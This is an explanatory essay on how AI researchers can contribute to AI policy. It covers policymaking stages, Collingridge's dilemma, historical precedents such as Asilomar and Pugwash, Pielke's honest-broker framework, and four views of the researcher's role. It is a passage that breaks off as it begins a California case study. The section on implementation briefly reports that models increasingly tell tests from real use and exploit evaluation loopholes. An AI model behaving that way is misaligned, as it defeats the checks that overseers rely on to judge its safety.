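# What AI researchers can realistically contribute to global AI policy

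## How AI policy is made and where researchers enter it

AI policy is the set of laws, regulations, treaties, technical standards and public promises through which governments and companies try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. It covers subjects such as police use of face recognition, weapons that choose their own targets, and the testing of the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Few of the officials who write the rules know the technology in detail, and it changes while they write. Governments therefore turn to AI researchers, meaning people who do technical research on AI in a university, company, non-profit or government body, and many researchers offer help uninvited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from around the world, repeats the common view that policymakers need the scientific community's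 help to manage the risks of AI. How much that help achieves depends a good deal on who has the power to act on it.

### Who decides

National legislatures hold the broadest powers. They can ban a use of AI, require licences or tests, make developers liable for harm, and allocate money for research. They usually leave the details to agencies, which write technical rules, carry out inspections and issue fines within the limits of the law. Agencies that fund research can also attach safety conditions to a grant and withdraw the money from anyone who ignores them.

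The European Union legislates for 27 countries at once, and its AI Act applies to any company that sells into the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

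The United Nations can impose much less. Its General Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. States discuss autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They decide by consensus there, so a single government can block a text. A UN scientific panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, writes reports but does not make rules.

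Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish detailed technical standards on, for example, how a company should record and manage the risks of its AI systems. Companies adopt these by choice until a law or a contract refers to them. When a law refers to a standard, the committee of engineers that wrote it has in effect written part of the law.

Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. Most such measures remained voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements. A company can quickly strengthen or weaken its voluntary commitments.

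### From agenda to enforcement

The usual division of policymaking into agenda, options, decision, implementation and enforcement simplifies real politics, but it helps show where technical knowledge enters. For example, a rule might require developers to test every frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, for dangerous abilities before release.

Before anyone drafts such a rule, the subject has to get onto the legislature's agenda, which is crowded with other issues. Research helps by making a danger concrete, which gives a minister more to act on than general unease. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

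Officials then draw up options, such as leaving testing to the companies, requiring it only above some level of capability, or making developers wait for a regulator's approval. Researchers know which tests exist, what they cost and how often they miss something. They also know of policy designs that an official might not think of, such as the "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises a particular safeguard once a model shows a particular ability. Some advisers only lay out the choices, while others press for one. The political scientist Roger Pielke calls the first group honest brokers and the second issue advocates.

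Technical knowledge probably counts for least at the moment of decision. In a 2018 lecture summarised by the Royal Society (2018), Britain's academy of sciences, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten told machine learning researchers that politicians face competing priorities, hear from many people claiming expertise, and have to choose on incomplete information. He advised researchers to take posts as advisers or civil servants, because they have to be present to influence a policy's design directly, and to find out first what officials have already heard. Even then, a researcher who is right about testing may lose the argument to a finance ministry worried about investment.

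Once a law passes, agencies and standards bodies decide what counts as a test, including the tasks, the pass mark, and how hard testers must try to draw out hidden abilities. This stage gets little publicity and needs more technical skill than any before it. It is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a procedure that looked sound when the legislature voted may no longer work when developers apply it.

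Finally, enforcement needs people who can check developers' claims. Arms control offers an example. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example to point out that AI has no equivalent to the detector. Nobody can yet measure a model in a way that would convince experts on all sides that it will do no harm.

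### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers must also decide when to write a rule, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

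David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology early on, when it cannot foresee the effects, but by the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, carmakers could have changed almost anything about the car, but none of them could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. These effects are now well known, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing those other things too.

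Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. The objection seems right, but partial foresight is possible, and researchers can help provide it. Even a rough estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is can help a government decide how much to spend on caution.

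Regulators have also done better than the starkest form of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes many regulatory successes to the fact that new technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms. Engineers can work out what a new engine will emit because they already understand combustion, so regulators can act before the damage occurs. The article groups AI with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which are much harder to regulate because each name covers many different activities and the risks depend heavily on what people do with them. A rule written for the whole category can easily restrict harmless activities and miss dangerous ones.

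Rapid adoption adds to the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so habits and businesses are forming around the technology before the evidence is available. Governments can partly address this by starting with rules that produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks them to establish more transparency and reporting by frontier developers, so that researchers can study risks they now have to guess at. This comes close to what Collingridge wanted, because a government can easily drop a reporting requirement that turns out to be useless. But reporting doesn't prevent harm by itself, and someone still has to know what developers should report.

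### What researchers offer, and what counts as realistic

Researchers' most familiar contribution to governments is evidence from measuring what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. A single study seldom settles a question, so much of the work is evidence synthesis, in which experts weigh many studies and write one account that non-specialists can use. The leading example in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to the 2026 edition, which makes no specific policy recommendations.

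Researchers can also point to beneficial uses of AI, in medicine or science for instance, that deserve public support. They can warn of risks, and have mostly warned about misuse, especially autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. They can help governments by forecasting what AI is likely to be able to do by the time a law takes effect. The most ambitious proposal is to build provably safe systems. It relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof, with each step checked by a computer, that a system meets an exact written specification of what it must or must not do. If that worked, regulators could require the proof.

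A contribution is realistic here if researchers are competent to make it, someone with power can use it, and there is a record of this happening. Competence has to match the claim, since knowing how a model works does not qualify someone to predict how a rival government will respond to a treaty. Even excellent advice has no effect if no legislature, agency or company has the means or the motive to follow it. A record matters because it is easy to credit researchers with influence afterwards, when the government may have had its own reasons for doing what they recommended. Requiring a record puts new ideas at a disadvantage, because they have had little time to acquire one.

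### Precedents from physics and biology

AI researchers who want a larger part in policy often look to the example of physicists and biologists. Fujimoto and Benz take nuclear arms control as their model. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on cooperation among people who work on AI policy, draws on scientists' campaigns against missile defences and on the 1975 Asilomar meeting about genetic engineering. The results of such efforts have varied widely.

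In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, tried to prevent the bomb's surprise use on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed a demonstration on a desert or barren island and warned of an arms race in which other nations might overcome the American head start in only three or four years. The forecast was sound, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but the report did not change American policy. When James Franck took it to Washington, an aide falsely said that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was out of town, and Stimson may never have read it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Other scientists also advised the government. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues saw "no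 acceptable alternative to direct military use", though they too disclaimed special competence on the political questions.

The Pugwash conferences had better access. They began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in a Nova Scotia village, and participants always attended as private individuals. In its own history, published by the Nobel Prize as *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Pugwash claims a useful background role in the 1963 test ban and several later treaties. Participants in the negotiations have also credited it. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, the historians Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) are more guarded. They think Pugwash arguably shaped the climate of opinion and may have shaped policy directly, but private talks and classified files make its influence hard to establish.

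The Asilomar conference had the clearest result. In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and researchers everywhere observed it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued such guidelines in 1976. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), every institution with NIH funding had to comply, private companies complied voluntarily, and the NIH later relaxed the rules as the early fears came to look greatly overstated.

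The comparison with AI is imperfect, however. The biologists belonged to a small field whose members knew one another, and they depended on public money, so a funding agency could enforce their guidelines. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, mentions company representatives at the meeting, but little commercial investment yet depended on the outcome. Private companies lead AI development and compete for first place, and a condition on research grants would barely affect them. AI researchers deliberately chose Asilomar for their own meeting in 2017, where they drew up a list of principles. *Getting democracy wrong*, a study of that process, faults it for restricting public engagement and strengthening industry's control over AI governance.

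Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, also doubted that its method would work as well for later disputes, in which economic self-interest and conflicting ethical convictions had already taken hold. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) attributed the meeting's success partly to timing, because the scientists raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form.

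## Four views of what researchers should contribute

Berg's doubts about repeating Asilomar apply fairly strongly to AI. Companies have already invested enormous sums in the technology, and people already disagree on moral grounds about uses such as police cameras and weapons, so researchers who offer to help are entering an existing dispute. Researchers and their critics also disagree about what that help should be. Some think researchers should supply evidence and leave the choice to governments. Others want them to warn the public and campaign for particular rules. A third group wants them to build the technical tools that rules need to work. A fourth, more sceptical group would keep researchers' role small. Many people hold two of these views at once.

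### Pielke's four roles

Roger Pielke's 2007 book, *The Honest Broker*, offers useful terms for this disagreement. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, his online introduction to the book, describes four roles. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that anyone quite fits this description, because grants come with expectations of relevance. The science arbiter answers a decision maker's factual questions, usually as a member of an expert committee. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. The honest broker tries to clarify the options or add to them. Pielke compares this role to a travel website such as Expedia, which shows people where they could go and leaves the decision to them.

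Suppose a minister is considering a rule that developers must test frontier models before release, and an arbiter, an advocate and a broker all have the same research. The arbiter would tell the minister how often existing tests miss a dangerous ability. The advocate would argue for or against the rule. The broker would compare compulsory tests with alternatives, such as inspections after release or liability for damage, and explain what each would probably cost and achieve.

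The roles reflect different ideas of democracy, as a review of the book in American Scientist explains. Pielke associates one idea with James Madison, the fourth US president, who saw politics as a contest between interest groups. On this view, scientists use their knowledge to help a side, like anyone else. Pielke associates the other idea with the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, for whom experts serve democracy by making the choices clear enough for others to decide. Pielke thinks a healthy system needs people in all four roles. He worries mainly about a shortage of brokers, who need institutions to support them, while advocates come forward without encouragement.

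The right role for an expert depends on the dispute. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national abortion policy. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so once a forecaster has worked out where it is heading, people know what to do. On abortion, people disagree about values, and the blog Impact Analysis (2009) explains in its account of the framework that reducing scientific uncertainty will not end that kind of disagreement. In such disputes, an expert can advocate or broker, but can't settle the matter by answering questions. AI policy contains both kinds of problem, often within a single bill. Whether a model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen is close to the tornado case, while whether police may scan the faces in a crowd is much closer to the abortion case, however accurate the scanner is.

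Pielke also thinks one person can almost never act as an honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so committees do it better. A broker should also have, in the words of The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, "no stake or stated interest in the outcome". This is hard to meet in AI, where companies employ or fund so many of the experts.

Pielke's harshest criticism is for stealth issue advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as though it followed from the science. In a 2007 book chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he warned that scientists' advocacy often takes this form. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused even the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science,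 of practising it. This is awkward for the *International AI Safety Report*, which took the IPCC as its inspiration. Even a panel that makes no recommendations can favour one policy through the assumptions in its analysis.

Scholars have begun to look for Pielke's roles in AI rulemaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) classifies the evidence that people and organisations cite in comments on proposed US policy as brokering if it widens the options and as advocacy if it narrows them.

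### Supply the evidence and leave the choice to governments

In his lecture *Machine Learning Meets Public Policy*, Ed Felten (2018) gave machine learning researchers a reason for modesty that many scientists find hard to accept. He told them that democracy "is not a search for truth", and considered this a strength. He described democracy as an algorithm for resolving disagreements that can decide any question in a fixed amount of time, however hard. Voting makes this possible because voters don't first have to agree on the underlying issues. Researchers who expect politics to work like peer review will find it maddening, but if they accept Felten's description, they can ask which facts would help people who will continue to disagree.

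Felten told AI researchers that they had a duty to take a more active part in public life, Axios reported in *AI makers get political*, and that they should stop assuming they know what is best for people. People whose lives the technology will change should have some say in how it does so. He therefore wanted a two-way conversation, according to the Royal Society, and warned researchers against seeing themselves simply as providers of scientific truth. He also asked universities and employers to reward policy work, so that people could move between research and government without wrecking their careers.

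The fullest recent statement of the evidence view is a paper in *Science* from July 2025 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 other scholars. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said its main idea is to use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a shortage of good evidence doesn't paralyse governments. He and his colleagues point out that fields differ over what counts as evidence. Health officials look for randomised trials, while economic officials will act on a model's forecast. AI has no settled standard of evidence and no established procedure for deciding which findings are credible.

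The paper's central concept is marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as a search engine. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices could complete some dangerous laboratory step with only the internet, and that 13 could do it with a chatbot as well. The marginal risk is the extra three. A regulator who looks only at the 13 will blame the chatbot for harm that would happen without it, and may miss that the other ten call for a different remedy, such as checks by the firms that sell biological materials. One weakness of the concept is that if evaluators compare each new model with a world that already contains the previous one, every step may look small while the total danger grows. The choice of baseline is therefore partly political.

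Most of the proposals are meant to get evidence out of the companies that hold it. Governments would give developers reasons to test their models before release and to bring in trusted outsiders. Everyone involved would disclose the conditions of the tests, including who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they could publish unfavourable results. Major companies would have to describe their safety practices to the public as well as to officials, because journalists, academics and citizens often discover harm. After release, a system like the American one for reporting cyberattacks would collect reports of AI incidents. When the proposals were written, nobody had settled who should report, to whom, or what counted as an incident.

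Outside researchers need legal protection too. Testing a model's safeguards means trying to break them, which companies' terms of service usually forbid, so an honest tester risks a ban or a lawsuit. The paper proposes a safe harbour, modelled on one in American cybersecurity, for researchers who follow rules of conduct and report what they find responsibly. It also recommends strengthening defences outside the model, for instance by fixing insecure software, which protects people from hackers whether or not they use AI.

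Their last proposal is that governments help experts reach a scientific consensus, including on what is still unknown. The report by Bengio and colleagues is a start. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) would give the task to the conference where Felten spoke, one of the largest in machine learning. The *Science* authors expect this to be hard because the field disagrees deeply even about basic matters such as the rate of progress. They favor if-then rules for the same reason, since people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

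An obvious objection is that demands for evidence have a bad history. The *Science* paper describes how the tobacco industry exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and how fossil fuel companies misled the public about harms that their own internal reports anticipated. According to a University of Cambridge summary, Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias propose requiring less evidence. Under their system of "minimum viable evidence", panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities would decide how much evidence of a technological harm is enough to start testing remedies. This seems a reasonable change to the evidence view, but it also shows that somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that researchers have no special standing to do so.

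In Pielke's terms, the *Science* paper mixes brokering with advocacy. It recommends particular policies, and a company that would rather disclose nothing will see it as opposition. But those policies are mostly ways to gather information, and the paper leaves governments to choose how much risk to accept and in exchange for what.

### Warn the public and campaign

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a joke to argue that researchers should give warnings. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines that a superior alien civilisation e-mails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an out-of-office reply. Russell thinks that governments, and much of his own field, have responded in much the same way to the prospect of machines more capable than people. In *Time* in 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made a similar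 comparison with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media dismiss a comet heading for Earth.

Russell and Tegmark appeal to a duty to speak that comes from learning of a danger before the public does. Voters can see smoke from a factory but not what a model did in a laboratory last month, so they cannot begin to protect themselves if the people in the laboratory keep quiet. The Chicago scientists behind the 1945 Franck report justified speaking out in the same way, describing themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". More recently, *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, from the Breakthrough Institute, asks whether climate scientists who fear that inaction endangers society are morally obliged to promote the policies that seem to follow from their findings.

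Campaigners believe researchers should speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies today's neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about these dangers without considering how this affected the company.

Campaigners also argue that a broker who presents policy choices evenly in practice helps whoever gains from delay. A company generally needs nobody's permission to train a larger model, so development continues while experts set out the options, and doing nothing becomes the default policy. Campaigners therefore want to move the burden of proof onto developers, as the law does with medicines, which a manufacturer may not sell until trials have shown that they work and are acceptably safe. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a *Science* article by Hinton, Russell,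 Yoshua Bengio and others, calls for frontier developers to show that their plans keep the risks within acceptable limits. It also calls for major companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

Much of the argument's force comes from the possibility of irreversible harm. Safety rules usually improve after accidents, as they have in aviation, but a society that had lost control of its most capable systems might not get the chance to improve its rules. Someone who puts the chance of this at even a few per cent will find it unreasonable to wait for conclusive evidence, which might arrive together with the disaster, while someone who puts it at one in a million will find the campaign alarmist. The view therefore depends heavily on estimates about systems that do not yet exist, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

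The campaigning has included open letters calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development, several of them organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. Russell also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, urging it to make companies withdraw systems that break basic rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. He did not accept that a rule was unfair to developers just because it would be hard for them to follow.

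The Breakthrough Institute says that politically visible scientists may undermine their own authority. Pielke thinks they can limit the damage by being open about what they are doing. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has two roles. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which recommends no specific policies, and he also campaigns in his own name for strong ones. Pielke's framework allows this, but under it Bengio must keep the two roles separate, and readers must notice which one he is speaking in.

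### Build the tools that rules assume

A legislature can require something that nobody knows how to do. To find such cases, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared what AI policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China required with what researchers could then deliver. They found gaps at every point they examined, from the data that goes into a model to the text and images that come out.

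The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of high-risk systems to use data with appropriate statistical properties and to mitigate possible biases. Doing so requires a definition of fairness, and experts have not generally agreed on one. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and requires the developer to notify the Commission. But when Reuel and colleagues wrote, outsiders had no way to verify that a company was training a large model, so the rule depended on companies being honest. One idea was to design chips that limit or report the computations they perform.

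The Act also requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, although nobody had yet written evaluations for many of the relevant risks. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms required companies to spread "positive energy" and stop negative information. Developers can steer a model towards a set of values, but they can't guarantee that it will follow them, and users find ways around the safeguards.

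A rule of this kind fails and also does harm. Companies can claim to comply when the regulator cannot prove otherwise, and the paperwork falls hardest on small firms and academic laboratories. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or approval schemes may protect the largest companies from competition. They conclude that technical researchers should choose some of their problems based on what governments are trying to enforce. Their examples include better ways of evaluating models, secure access for auditors, and methods for establishing where content came from.

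They also want more researchers inside government. They cite a survey of American graduates, published in 2017, in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs took government jobs and more than 65% went into the private sector. They use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the danger of missing expertise. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software that played a part in two fatal crashes, so the software was classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. Industry pressure and limited resources also contributed.

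Standards bodies have the opposite problem. They have plenty of experts, but most come from the industry concerned. This does little harm when everybody wants the same thing, such as plugs that fit sockets. It becomes dangerous when the standard determines what a company must spend on safety, since the committee may then write rules that suit its members. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Reuel and colleagues see independent researchers on these committees as a partial defence. They admit that such work can reduce a researcher's salary or delay tenure, and they would like universities and governments to compensate for some of this.

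The most ambitious toolmakers advocate provably safe systems. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark are among them, which helps explain why they think it is fair to put the burden of proof on developers.

One advantage of the toolmaking view is that a working tool stays useful when governments change. Reuel and colleagues analysed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but a good evaluation method would have remained useful afterwards. A new tool also gives policymakers an option they did not have before, which is what Pielke wants from an honest broker. The risk is that governments come to regulate whatever researchers can measure and neglect the rest. Reuel and colleagues recognise this danger. They reject the idea that technology alone can solve these problems, and say that governing AI unavoidably involves value judgements.

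### Keep the role small

Those who would limit the researcher's part rely on separate arguments, which come from people with little else in common.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, who was acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for part of 2022, made the democratic objection in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*. Lazar's research group summarises it, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, as a case against a narrowly technical approach to safety, which misses the social setting in which a system causes harm. Lazar and Nelson write that people use unchecked digital technologies "to pursue power and profit" at the expense of rights, justice and democracy (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).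 On this view, making AI safe includes protecting those values, and knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody special authority over them.

Others have made the point more strongly. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) complained in *How AI Fails Us* that the prevailing vision of AI tends to concentrate decision-making "in an engineering elite". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* notes that the expertise needed for legitimate harm prevention often lies outside the companies that build the models. For example, a hospital's nurses may know more than its software supplier about how a triage system will fail on a busy night. Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford in November 2023 that brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical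 AI Safety*, 2024). An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes that work on AI safety seldom includes community groups.

Some safety researchers reply that a broad definition of safety blurs distinct problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing this and making banks' lending systems fair are different projects that need different names. Albergotti adds that no single agency could cover every effect of AI, and that grouping bioweapons with disputes about diversity exposes the bioweapons issue to party politics. Nelson answers that work on the safety of algorithms always had a broad scope, and that the British government's AI Safety Institute narrowed it to technical questions about future systems.

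None of this quite answers the objection about authority. A better answer is that people need facts in order to act on their values. A citizen who cares about fair lending still has to learn whether a bank's system treats applicants unfairly. Lazar and Nelson do not seem to dispute this, and Nelson co-wrote the *Science* paper on evidence with 19 others. Their objection applies to researchers who move from "this system fails one time in twenty" to "so the government should ban it" without noticing that the second claim also depends on a value judgment. Researchers can still contribute plenty, provided they work with others to decide what counts as harm.

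People who lobby for AI regulation in Washington have a different complaint. They believe that research seldom changes a law unless somebody takes it to lawmakers, and that their own movement has too many researchers and too few advocates. One of them estimated from organisations' public websites and staff profiles that in 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers on AI governance and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The estimate is rough because it relies on one person's reading of job titles and leaves out government staff.

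The complaint rests on the ratio of researchers to advocates. Research supports advocacy as a surveyor supports a building crew. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but if only two people are on the site, it would be foolish for one of them to survey all year. The lobbyists point to "orphaned" policies, proposals that researchers have published but nobody has turned into a bill. Their favourite example is the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share extreme profits with the rest of humanity. Researchers proposed it in 2020, and five years later nobody had drafted the wording that a company would need to adopt it.

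People also learn things from drafting a law that they would not learn from a literature review. When the Center for AI Policy, a small lobbying group, wrote a model law, congressional staff kept asking which government department would run the proposed office. The group then learned that one obvious candidate, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did not want to enforce anything.

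*Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reports that one campaigner with no political network persuaded about a third of the people he approached to take the risk of extinction seriously. This is some encouragement for direct lobbying, though taking the risk seriously is a long way from voting for a law.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agree that researchers rarely influence policy but reject the conclusion drawn from this. In *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that most of their dealings with policymakers have no discernible effect, but that when they do make a difference, it is far larger than anything they could achieve through academic work. They also describe researchers doing much of the work of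 taking research to policymakers themselves. Kapoor, for example, testified before the New Jersey Assembly on four bills about deepfakes.

They also found that six government transparency proposals often did not specify exactly how developers should report, a detail that researchers are well placed to fill in. Others who favour AI regulation defend the surplus of research, arguing that many ideas look good until somebody examines them, so a sensible system should produce more proposals than it drafts into policy. That seems right about the number of ideas, but it does not justify a movement spending most of its money on producing them.

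The remaining argument for a small role is that expert warnings can serve the companies they appear to threaten. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) describes a debate among factions, some of whose members seek business revenue while others worry about national security, and urges lawmakers to look for the subtext. *The AGI Mythology*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies have made the transformative power of their systems central to their pitch to investors. On this reading, a professor who announces that these systems may soon outstrip humanity is advertising them for free. If the warning then leads to licences that only rich companies can afford, those companies benefit from the licensing as well as the publicity.

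Campaigners can answer that a warning may be true even if somebody profits from it, although the profit is a reason to check it. The worry about licences is more serious, but it concerns how a rule is designed. The AI Act's threshold puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of very large ones, and the *Science* paper proposes disclosure duties in proportion to what a developer can bear, although it treats computing power alone as a poor measure of risk. The objection is strongest against researchers who demand approval schemes without asking who could comply with them.

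### A missing quadrant

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position that cuts across these views. They were launching STABL, a non-profit research group, and placed it on a chart with two scales. One scale is for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other is for how seriously they take the obstacles that slow that transformation, including regulation, professional habits and the time organisations need to change.

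Kapoor and colleagues call people who take only AI's power seriously technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. They put many chief executives of AI companies in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both assume that capability decides everything and disagree only about whether to speed it up or slow it down. People who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues agree with them that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preservation becomes the goal, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

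STABL belongs in the remaining corner, where Kapoor and colleagues see few others. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right but should go on to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. They apply similar reasoning to risk. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want many layers of defence, and they call society's resilience the most neglected layer.

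Of the four views, this one comes closest to supplying evidence, as expected from a group that includes the lead author of the *Science* paper and another of its signatories. STABL plans to measure benefits and harms, and to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research on their own. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues also speak openly of advocacy, and they share the democratic critics' interest in institutions. They disagree with campaigners such as Russell and Hinton about where the danger is best addressed.

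A campaigner would say that the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues rely on will hold only while AI needs people to get things done, and that automating AI research could end that period abruptly. They take this possibility seriously enough to measure it. If they have misjudged how quickly it could happen, the institutions they hope to reform will not have time to change.

### The factual questions that divide them

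Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a society should accept for the sake of new medicines, and no historical record will settle it. A good deal of it, though, turns on facts:

- Does evidence from researchers reach the people who write the rules, and do the rules change as a result? The authors of the *Science* paper have to hope so, and the Washington lobbyists doubt that it happens without professional help.
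- Can researchers identify in advance the uses of AI that deserve public support, or do they overrate what they have built?
- When researchers have warned about autonomous weapons and surveillance, did binding rules follow, and would governments have written them anyway?
- Can warnings about frontier models persuade governments to control the pace of development while companies and states are racing one another?
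- Are forecasts of AI's abilities accurate enough for a legislature to plan by? Both the case for early warning and the case for relying on slow institutions depend on the answer.
- Will the missing tools, including proofs of safety, exist by the time regulators need them?
- Do researchers speak independently of the companies that employ and fund them, and do they agree with one another enough for a minister to act on what they say?

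## Does scientific evidence reach the people who write the rules?

Evidence from AI researchers does reach the people who write rules, and in California anyone can trace it from an expert report to sections of a statute. It is harder to show that the evidence changed a decision. Officials like to cite research and can do so easily. Presidents Biden and Trump both invoked science, though they wanted very different things from regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* notes that Biden told federal agencies in 2021 to base their decisions on the best available science. Trump withdrew that instruction and in 2025 issued an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science".

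Some officials make a decision first and then look for research to support it. Research is more likely to have influenced a provision if the provision entered the bill only after the research appeared, or if it contains a technical detail that a politician would be unlikely to invent. The most convincing sign of influence would be a decision that went against what the official, or the strongest lobby, had wanted beforehand. Governments can also commit in advance to act on findings that nobody has made yet, which stops them choosing the findings to fit the decision.

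### From an expert report to a law in California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier models. It would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a model that cost over $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and created a state board to set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then asked three experts to help the state find a workable approach: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final version in June.

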